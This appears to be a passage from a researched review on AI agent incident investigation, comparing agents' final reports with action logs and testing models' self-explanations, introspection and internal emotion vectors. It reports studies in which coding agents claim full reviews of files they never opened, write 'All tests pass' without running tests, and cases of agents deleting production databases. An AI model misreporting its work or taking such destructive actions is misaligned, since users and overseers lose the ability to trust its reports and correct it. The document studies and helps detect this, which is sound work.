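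Ezell and colleagues, whose framework sorts the causes of agent incidents, have proposed rules that would make such investigations less dependent on what a company decides to share. They ask for three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. The list does not include explanations the agent gives afterwards. They separate what every incident report should contain from what developers should keep and provide on request. Access to the system matters most for cases like Mythos 5's, because without it nobody outside the company could repeat the reruns.

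A newer proposal, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), catalogues 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022 so that they can be compared. Each record links to its evidence and has labels for the agent's causal role, the type of disclosure, the mechanism and the outcome. The labels can also mark missing information. An entry for the Replit incident could therefore say that nobody knows why the database looked empty, rather than give "panicked" as the mechanism. Actual harm occurred in 24 per cent of the 336 cases in which a generative system acted, but the catalogue can't show how risky agents are in general, because that figure depends on which events people chose to disclose.

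The review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents a field in its infancy. One method it describes is fault-tree analysis, in which investigators work backwards from an accident through the conditions that could have combined to produce it. It cites a study in which language models inferred candidate causes from incident reports. This could save a lot of work, but many reports quote the agent's confession at length and mention its permissions briefly or not at all. Investigators should therefore tell the model whether each statement in a report comes from a log, a person or the agent.

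## Agents' reports compared with their action logs

Anthropic and AISI had the full record of a few serious incidents. Most of what agents write about their own work is more routine, such as a message at the end of a programming job listing the files changed and the tests that passed. Several research teams have compared messages like these with the action logs. Their results give a baseline for judging an agent's confession, because agents wrote these messages when nobody was angry and usually nothing had been lost.

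### Three records of the same session

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, published in September 2026 by Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich of Texas Tech University, is the largest comparison of agents' reports with their logs. It covers 5,851 coding sessions and 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share. Anthropic's Claude Code was used in 83 per cent of the sessions.

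The researchers compare the agent's stated plan, its action log, and its report, meaning its final message to the user. To compare prose with tool calls, they convert all three into sequences of action types, such as read, write and execute.

Suppose an agent says it will read a settings file and a login page, edit both, and run the tests. Its plan P is then read, read, write, write, execute. Its log L has 60 actions, 45 reads followed by 15 edits, with no test run. In its report R, the agent says it completed all five planned steps. The four claims about reading and editing match actions in the log, but the claim about running the tests does not.

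Two of the measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of action types that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the share of the log that no claim refers to | 1 − matched actions ÷ length(L) | 1 − 4/60 = 0.933 |
| Divergence: how far the agent departed from its plan | 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ length(P) | 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 |
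| Repair: how much more the report resembles the plan than the log | LCS(R, P) ÷ length(R) − LCS(R, L) ÷ length(R) | 5/5 − 4/5 = 0.2 |

Omission would still be 0.933 if the agent had left out the false claim about the tests, because it measures only how complete a report is, not whether it is true.

### Why a short report omits almost everything

Mean omission was 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, mostly because the reports made far fewer claims than there were actions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and each claim could match at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 0.932, even if every claim is true. The median score was 0.949. High omission is not a fault in itself, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few developers would read it.

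Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a model and asked it to list the types of action in the log. They scored each list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were in the log with the share of the log that the model listed. The mean score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length also limits this score. In the example, a truthful report of four actions would score 0.125 if the model listed just those four.

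The omission rate in the agents' reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is statistically significant but far too small to help anyone identify the sessions that went wrong.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested whether readers of agents' reports can find out what they need to know. They used 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, on topics such as failed attempts and remaining risks. A model answered 52.0 per cent correctly when it had read only the agent's reports, and 92.7 per cent when it had the full record. In one task, the agent discovered that changing a password could later cause a server error on the user's other devices, but a reader of its progress reports could not have learned when this would happen.

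The reports often mentioned the subject of a question but gave too little detail to answer it. Two human annotators attributed more than half of the gap of about 41 points to this lack of detail. The gap is more informative than either percentage alone, because the tasks were not a random sample and models wrote the questions and graded most of the answers.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often departed from their plans. Mean divergence was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log. Divergence did not predict whether a developer would later have to correct the code. The median repair score was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the score rose steeply with divergence, and was about 0.77 higher in a session that did not follow its plan at all than in one that followed it completely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude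 that the further an agent departs from its plan, the more its report drifts back toward the plan.

This would matter to an investigator because an agent that had abandoned its plan might report the plan as if it had carried it out. However, the definitions alone produce part of the result. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Any overlap between the report and the plan is then also an overlap with the log, so repair can't be above zero. The highest possible repair score increases with divergence.

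The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the problem. They could measure its size by swapping reports between sessions and recalculating the slope, since a report from another session can't have drifted toward this session's plan. Without that comparison, the drift is a reasonable hypothesis with some support. They caution that the drift concerns the order of actions and doesn't show that an agent intended to mislead or made a false claim about the outcome.

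### A failed check and a later count by hand

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether the claims were true using simple matching rules, and gave the claims that the rules could not settle to a language model. This method found no support in the log for 35.3 per cent of claims. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had found support for 67 per cent of these claims, but the human coder found it for only 36 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model's verdict was more favourable to the agent than the coder's.

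They therefore published the 35.3 per cent figure but rightly drew no conclusion from it about how often agents make false claims. Reporting the failed check also warns others who want to use a model for this job. The hand-checked cases are still useful as examples. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. Another wrote "Created PR #117", but its log contained no command to create a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project).

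Two months later, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) published *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which includes a manual check of 435 reports from the same collection. One researcher compared the reports with the records and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent). The share of individual claims that were false must be lower, because most reports make several claims.

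Yang and colleagues classified the errors in 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user objected. Agents overstated their success in 69 per cent of the claims and misreported which actions they had taken in only 4 per cent. In one case of overstated success, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". The merge and the tests were real, but the agent had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update did not change.

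A smaller category, with 25 of the claims (7 per cent), is the most relevant to incident investigations. In these claims, the agent stated a cause that the evidence did not establish. For example, one agent was investigating why an app played no sound. A delegated assessment had suggested that a component might not be receiving audio, but the agent's final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio. An agent can drop a "might" in the same way when it explains a failure afterwards. Gemini CLI kept the hedge in its confession, where it wrote that the command had "likely failed silently".

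Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had taken back, but set 56 aside because they couldn't determine from the records what was wrong with the claims. An agent's admission was therefore not always enough to establish the error.

### Files that the agents never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a claim that is unusually easy to check, namely that an agent has read the files it was asked to review. They gave twelve models five jobs:

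- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing the configuration of a company's servers
- deciding whether a payments service was ready for release
- checking 240 mathematical proofs
- planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog

Each model attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The agents were prompted to report how they had scoped the review.

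The researchers identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They used a generous test, counting a file as opened if even one of these lines appeared in the results of tool calls by the agent or its subagents. A language model then read the agent's final message and the list of unopened files, and classified what the agent had said about its coverage. When the researchers repeated this classification eight times for each incomplete review, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 per cent of the time.

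The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as full payment-card numbers in stored data.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| It left files unopened and admitted this | 152 | 77% |
| It left files unopened and did not mention this | 213 | 42% |
| It left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the final message was misleading because the agent claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. That rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had "read all 240". The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

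Replit's agent was wrong about backups it couldn't see. The review study shows that access to the facts isn't enough for an accurate report, because the agents misreported which files they had opened even though their own tool calls showed this.

Smyth and colleagues also required some agents to divide the work among subagents. These agents left far fewer reviews incomplete, but 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 81 per cent for the other agents. Overall, delegation reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183, out of 600 runs in each condition.

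These rates come from long and tedious jobs, and the researchers chose large collections of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and software on small programming tasks. Most of them never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut.

How often agents falsely claim success also varies with the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined failed customer-service tasks in simulations. Agents claimed success in nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail simulations, but in only 3 per cent of those in a telecom simulation, where the simulated customer could check the result. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so the lower rate doesn't prove that checking made the agents more honest.

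### What developers notice

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, using a language model to find episodes of misalignment. It defines these as breakdowns that become visible when a developer corrects the agent or objects. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58 per cent of the 16,118 episodes found. In one, a developer asked whether a task was fully finished, and the agent answered that all ten parts were complete. In the next message, the developer sent an error about a missing database column.

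The 22.58 per cent is a share of episodes, and some episodes involved other problems too. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18 per cent of sessions could have contained one. Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer noticed and said so, so their figure doesn't measure the same thing as the 37 per cent that Yang and colleagues found. The three studies of real sessions are also not independent, because Tang's data include 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat and Yang's team took its examples of withdrawn claims from Tang's list.

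Misalignment became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a larger share of the episodes. Agents may have improved at programming faster than at describing their work. In 48 per cent of the self-reporting episodes, the researchers could not determine the cause from the conversation.

### When the summary is all there is

All these studies check claims about actions and results. Their methods could not test a statement such as "I panicked", so the 37 per cent figure does not estimate how often statements about emotion are false. Testing those statements requires evidence about the model itself.

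An investigator who has only the agent's summary can still check much of it against records that neither the agent nor its software controls. A project's version history shows which changes someone saved, a database may keep its own log of commands, and a hosting company can see which requests it received. The investigator should also ask the developer for the action log. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers worried about privacy could first share a version without personal information.

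If the session is still open, specific questions work better than a general "why". When Xu and colleagues asked agents directly about their own work, the agents answered 93.6 per cent of the questions correctly, nearly twice the rate for a reader of their reports. An investigator could ask which command the agent ran after a query came back empty, and what the command returned. This works only while the record is still in the context window. The questions in the study also had answers in the record, which may not be true of a question about motive.

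If an agent's summary doesn't mention an action, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't take it. An investigator might start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent ran a delete command. If agents report one action in eleven regardless of importance, a summary that mentions no deletion lowers that chance only to about 48 per cent. Agents may well mention deletions more often than routine reads, in which case an omission would be stronger evidence that no deletion happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletes, but give no separate omission rate for them. In the PocketOS case, the agent wrote a long and detailed confession but left out its search for a token.

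Admissions of unfinished work deserve more trust than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 final reports by coding agents with the records. The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true rate of false admissions could be above one in ten. The agents also made these admissions in ordinary reports, not in reply to an angry user. The result is a reason to believe an agent that writes "I did not run the tests", but not to believe the cause it gives or its estimate of the damage, which Replit's agent got wrong.

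When an agent claims success, the investigator should look in the log for the action that checked it, such as a test restore for "the backup works" or a test run on the final version of the code for "all tests pass." If the investigator can't find one, the claim is only a prediction.

Asking a second model whether an agent's summary sounds right is not a substitute for checking it against the records. Advani found that models judging whether an agent had succeeded were swayed by confident closing language, even when they could read the whole conversation. Those models were older, and newer ones can do better with the right instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a procedure based on their categories of false claim, it caught 87 per cent of the false claims, compared with 60 per cent when they simply asked it to find some. In both tests, though, the model could compare the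 reports with the records.

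## Tests of whether models describe themselves accurately

Researchers can't tell from action logs whether an agent "panicked", but they can indirectly test an agent's claim that it did. One method is to change something that shouldn't affect the claim and see whether the claim changes anyway.

### A tool that does nothing

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested the self-reports of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data to a validation system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. Nobody told the models that the task was impossible. With every tool call, the model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

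The models could also call a tool named `reset_state`, which only returned a message that the reset was complete. It was described as a way to return to a neutral state and was recommended for "elevated processing strain or resistance". In one typical example, Gemini described itself as "stuck" and gave a rating of 6 when it called the tool. On its next call, it described itself as "ready to continue" and gave a 4, though it was no closer to finishing. None of the study's 200 runs succeeded. Over 283 uses of the tool, ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points.

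Ratings might fall after any break from the failed submissions, so in the control runs Szeider replaced the reset tool with `check_status`, which reported only that all services were running normally. Two further sets of runs separated the effect of the reset tool's description, which the model read in advance, from the effect of the reply it got after using the tool. The table gives the average change in rating.

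| Model | Reset tool | Status tool | Soothing description, plainer reply | Plainer description, soothing reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 |

The description alone produced the full effect. The reply alone had as large an effect for Gemini, a smaller one for Opus and Grok, and none for GPT-5.1. The test didn't fully separate the two, because the plainer description still offered "a fresh start" and the plainer reply still confirmed a reset. GPT-5.1's figures are small partly because it rarely reported much distress. Its average rating was about 2 when it called the reset tool, and the difference between its results for the two tools could be due to chance.

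The control doesn't fully rule out the possibility that ratings fell after a reset simply because they had been at a peak. The models chose when to call each tool, and the description invited them to call the reset tool when they were under strain. A rating taken at a peak tends to fall afterwards whatever happens, so this would affect the reset tool more than the status tool. But it wouldn't explain why ratings rose less over whole sessions with the reset tool. Between the first ten calls and the calls after the fortieth, Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 points in sessions with the status tool and by 1.26 in sessions with the reset tool. The other three models' ratings also rose less with the reset tool, though the difference was slight for Gemini.

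Szeider then added an instruction to the system prompt saying that ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding, and that words such as "strain" and "baseline" were cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset. Opus stopped using the tool altogether, and GPT-5.1 used it only 16 times, too few for a reliable comparison. Szeider writes in the abstract that the instruction did not suppress the effect, but that is true only of Gemini and Grok.

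Szeider allows for two readings of these results. Perhaps nothing changed inside the models, and they wrote what fit a story in which a tool had just helped them. Or perhaps the description did change their internal state, and they reported the change correctly, as a patient who takes a sugar pill may truly feel less pain. On either reading, the rating is poor evidence about the task, since a model that reports feeling calmer is no closer to success. If the first reading is right, an agent's statement "I panicked" is evidence only of what kind of conversation it was in. If the second is right, the statement could be a true report of a state that the conversation produced, and that state could affect what the agent does next.

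To decide between the readings, researchers need a measure of the state that doesn't depend on the model's words. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for four states in eight small open models. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a property from a model's internal activity. The researchers then asked the models during conversations to rate, for example, how happy they were from 0 to 9. When the researchers shifted the activity that a probe measured, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings therefore depended on the models' internal activity, which favours the second reading.

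However, the ratings mostly reflected the model's state after it had read the question. Even in the combinations with a clear link, the probe explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings when Martorell and Bianchi measured the state before the question, and 13.6 per cent when they measured it afterwards. The question shifted the measured state a lot, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. In 23 of the 32 combinations, the ratings also tracked the probe for a different state more closely than the probe for the state they were supposed to describe. The models were much smaller than Szeider's, so the figures may not carry over. But if larger models behave similarly, a user who asks an agent how it felt when it deleted the database will mostly learn about its state during the questioning.

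### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Researchers have been testing models' explanations of their decisions for longer than they have been testing models' reports of internal states. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at the answer, and checked whether models that followed the cue also mentioned it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models usually gave other reasons for biased answers, and their written reasoning acknowledged planted hints in only a minority of cases. These findings are a large part of the case against taking the reasoning a model writes as it works at face value.

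Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests are becoming less informative because the cues mislead newer models less often. Their own test assumes that a faithful explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases, and it doesn't need the model to make a mistake.

In one version, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age. Another model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the first model's answer and the second patient. It guesses what the first model will answer about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation correctly named age as the deciding factor, the guess made with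 the explanation should be more accurate.

The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right in 70 per cent of cases without explanations and 79 per cent with them, its error rate has fallen from 30 to 21 per cent, a gain of 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and found gains between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent, so even with the best explanations the error rate was still nearly two thirds of what it had been without them. These are net figures, since an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

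Explanations can't remove every error, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B could have achieved a gain of 77.8 per cent, whereas the model's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent. The average gain also differed by subject, at 42.8 per cent for cases about diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas.

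In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle, though plausible, can't have decided both answers.

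Mayne and colleagues also compared models' explanations of themselves with outsiders' explanations, a test Nisbett and Wilson had called for with people in 1977. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the outsiders'. This is some of the best evidence that models' explanations contain inside knowledge. It also suggests that an outsider's explanation can provide around nine tenths of their value.

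Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on altered inputs suit language models. They point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, and that artificial test cases may contain patterns a model can exploit. The objection about artificial cases has less force here because nearly all the cases came from real datasets. The objection about commas does apply, but this sensitivity would mostly lower the measured gains, so it can't explain why they are positive.

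The easy test conditions are a more serious limit for incident investigations. The models explained simple choices between two options, nobody was upset, and there was no damage to account for. Investigators can still use the method. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it should delete the volume much less often in replays where it learns beforehand that the volume holds production data. Two engineers could predict the results of a set of such replays, one after reading the agent's confession and the other without reading it. If the first engineer predicts no better than the second, the confession didn't help predict the agent's behavior.

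### Self-diagnosis and habits

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, DeepSeek V4 described its own bias more fluently than any other model and was also the most affected by it. Six models had to match three handwritten answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal. After the models learned the correct matches, DeepSeek used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet when it saw the answers with no information about their origin, it matched only 23 per cent correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence was 88 per cent. It attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 attempts.

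DeepSeek criticised itself more than GPT-4o did, and the difference seems to be one of style. DeepSeek made slightly more mistakes and so had more to explain, which could account for some of its self-criticism. But GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25 per cent, and mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations. DeepSeek's diagnosis may well be correct, since it did tend to assign formal writing to adults, but an outsider who had seen its guesses and the true ages could have reached the same diagnosis.

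The study used only three texts and a simple word search, so it can't show how common this is. It also didn't test whether the diagnosis helped, because each session ended with the explanation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* suggests giving the model the task again in the same session. An engineer whose agent has just promised always to ask before deleting could likewise give it a similar job on a copy of the database.

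Such a promise is a claim about a habit, and models are only moderately good at describing their habits. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models as agents on 86 everyday tasks, three times each. They classified the agents' behaviour in 23 respects, such as when an agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. Fourteen of the models then answered multiple-choice questions about how they typically behave. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour in 50.9 per cent of the respects, compared with 33.3 per cent for random choice. The rate ranged from 34.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

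Some of the mismatches may be classification errors. A language model did most of the classifying, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 84 per cent of the cases they checked. However, random choice is a low standard. Many of the models behave alike, so a model could score fairly well by describing a typical assistant. Asking each model to describe the others would show how much of the 50.9 per cent is self-knowledge.

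Earlier research did compare models with outsiders, with mixed results. *Looking Inward* (2024), the study by Felix Binder and colleagues that Edwards cited, found that self-prediction failed on some tasks, including those that required reasoning about a long output, such as a story. An agent's session is also long, which may be one reason for the many mismatches that Song and colleagues found. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes another study, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

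### Planting a thought and asking about it

A model's description of its internal state is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by putting a known state into the model. The method, called concept injection, takes the model's internal activity on text involving a concept and subtracts its activity on neutral text. The difference is a direction that represents the concept. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought, added such a direction to their activity in some trials, and asked whether they noticed anything. In one trial the concept was text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before the injection had affected any text from which it could have inferred the answer.

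Other researchers have since run related tests on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the parts of the model responsible. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a direction that earlier research had linked to pain. The table gives some of their success rates.

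| Study | Model | What the model had to do | Success | False alarms or chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Notice and name a concept | About 20% | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Notice a concept | Up to 53.9% | No false alarms in 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Notice and name it | Up to 13.9% | As above |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | Notice a concept | 10.8% | No false alarms |
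| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B | Pick the altered sentence | 37.7% or 89.6% | 11.1% by chance |
| Ferrara | Qwen2.5-32B | Name injected "pain" | 0 of 2,880 | 20% by random choice |

Lindsey's figure of 20 per cent is for the injection depth and strength that worked best. The false-alarm figure comes from a summary of the experiment in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). The two Claude models, both from 2025, did better than older ones, so newer models may exceed 20 per cent.

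Noticing a disturbance is evidently easier than naming it. When Qwen noticed an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 74.8 per cent of cases. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model really does detect that something is unusual, then invents what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour. If agents in ordinary use work the same way, an agent that writes "something went wrong in my processing and I panicked" might be right that something went wrong but only guessing that it was panic.

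Even Qwen's detection of injected thoughts is less specific than it seems. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, the injection also led it to answer yes in 29 per cent of trials when the researchers asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a tendency to agree doesn't explain all of those reports, though it probably explains some.

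Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more fundamental objection: a model might detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddness is in its own internal activity. They tested this by leaving the activity alone and writing in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Claude's pattern on the original test, with very few false alarms, and Llama had outscored Claude. But both often reported the obsession as an injected thought. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success on the original test doesn't prove that models can introspect.

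OLMo got the highest score in the table by picking the altered sentence 89.6 per cent of the time when Rubin and colleagues disturbed its first layer, but this score is also the easiest to overrate. It fell to 37.7 per cent when they disturbed a slightly deeper layer. A simple classifier could read the location from the model's activity with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and it did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. A disturbance this strong is easy to detect, so reporting where it happened doesn't require a general ability to inspect one's own computation.

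Training also affects the results. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the internal direction responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes this to training that teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, the low detection rates of unmodified models partly reflect what developers have taught them to write. Such training may also explain why Gemini told users who asked about its spirals of self-reproach that it has no feelings.

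Ferrara's experiment is the most troubling for anyone who relies on an agent's account. Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deleted a user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. With the "pain" direction active, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under a direction for sadness. But when asked about its state in a separate test, it never named pain, even though its activity contained enough information for a classifier to distinguish the two states almost perfectly.

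The model may have failed to report pain partly because "pain" is the wrong name for this state. When Ferrara had models in this state complete the phrase "I feel", they often produced words such as "guilty" or "ashamed" and never a word for physical pain. But the unmodified Qwen model didn't report any other change either. In the main experiment, all 17,640 of its reports were that nothing had changed, including thousands made with a state injected. An agent's explanation of its actions could therefore omit a state that made it far more likely to delete someone's files.

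Another of Lindsey's experiments concerns intentions, which matter more in most incidents. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply as if Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity before the word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore drew on its earlier internal activity as well as the transcript. An agent that writes "I meant to delete only the staging copy" could be doing the same. Its statement could also be wrong, since the experiment led Claude to claim an intention it never had.

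### Which self-reports have support

The best-supported self-reports name the fact or assumption behind a decision, such as "I took the empty list to mean that nobody used the table." They improve predictions of what a model will do, and investigators can test each one with replays. They may still be wrong, and may leave out most of what happened, as agents' routine reports do.

Some evidence supports agents' reports that something seemed unusual, at least when researchers caused the disturbance. The absence of such a report is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong. For example, if an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent was in an abnormal state, and the agent would report that state 20 per cent of the time with no false alarms, its silence lowers the chance only to about 44 per cent.

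An agent's claims about its habits, such as "I always ask before deleting", are more accurate than chance but wrong too often to replace counting how often the agent does what it claims. The same is true of a promise to behave differently, which is a claim about a habit the agent doesn't have yet. DeepSeek's results show that eloquent self-criticism is no reason to trust an agent's claims more.

There is little evidence that models' numerical ratings of distress measure anything outside the conversation. A change of wording can lower the ratings while the task stays just as hopeless, and asking for a rating can change the state being rated.

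Models' reports of specific emotions have the least support. Qwen3-235B could name an injected concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials, and an emotion that arises during ordinary work is probably harder to identify than a concept researchers have deliberately amplified. An agent's account, whether it says "I panicked" or sounds calm, is therefore weak evidence about whether it panicked. An internal state that resembles panic could still make an agent more likely to delete data. To find such a state, researchers have to measure and change it inside the model, as Anthropic has done with emotion vectors in Claude.

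## Emotion concepts inside Claude: when the emotional word may name a cause

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the internal activity of their company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that correspond to emotion words such as "desperate". Adding or subtracting those directions changed what Claude did. These results are the best reason so far to think that an emotional word could name part of the cause of a failure.

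### From stories to a direction

The researchers listed 171 emotion words. For each word, they had Claude write short stories about a character experiencing that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. This produced about 205,000 stories in all. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers at each token. They ignored the beginning of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet, and averaged the activity over the rest.

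The average for the "desperate" stories still contains a lot that has nothing to do with desperation, such as whatever is common to Claude's activity on any short story. The researchers therefore subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also recorded Claude's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the directions in which it varied most, and removed those too:

v = u − Σ (u · pₖ) pₖ

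Here u is what remains after the first subtraction, the pₖ are the main directions of variation in neutral text (enough to cover half the variation), and v is the finished emotion vector.

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers. It might average (5, 3) over the "desperate" stories and (4, 1) over all the stories, so u is (1, 2). If neutral text varies mainly in the first number, then p is (1, 0), and removing it leaves v = (0, 2). To take a reading at a later token, researchers measure how far the activity there points in the direction of v. To steer, they add a multiple of v to the activity while the model runs, or subtract one to push the other way.

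### Checks on new text

A vector built from stories about desperate people might represent melodramatic prose instead of desperation. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude on a large collection of other documents and confirmed that each vector was most active on passages that showed the matching emotion. They also wrote messages that implied an emotion without naming it. For example, a message from someone who had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice was meant to evoke "desperate".

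The most convincing check varied only the dose in a message from a user who says they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector gave a higher reading when the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user sounded equally cheerful in both. The vector evidently responds to what the message means, not just to the emotional words in it.

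The first steering test measured Claude's preferences between pairs of activities. The researchers scored the activities from Claude's choices using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. A 212-point gain would raise the chance of Claude choosing an activity from 50 to about 77 per cent.

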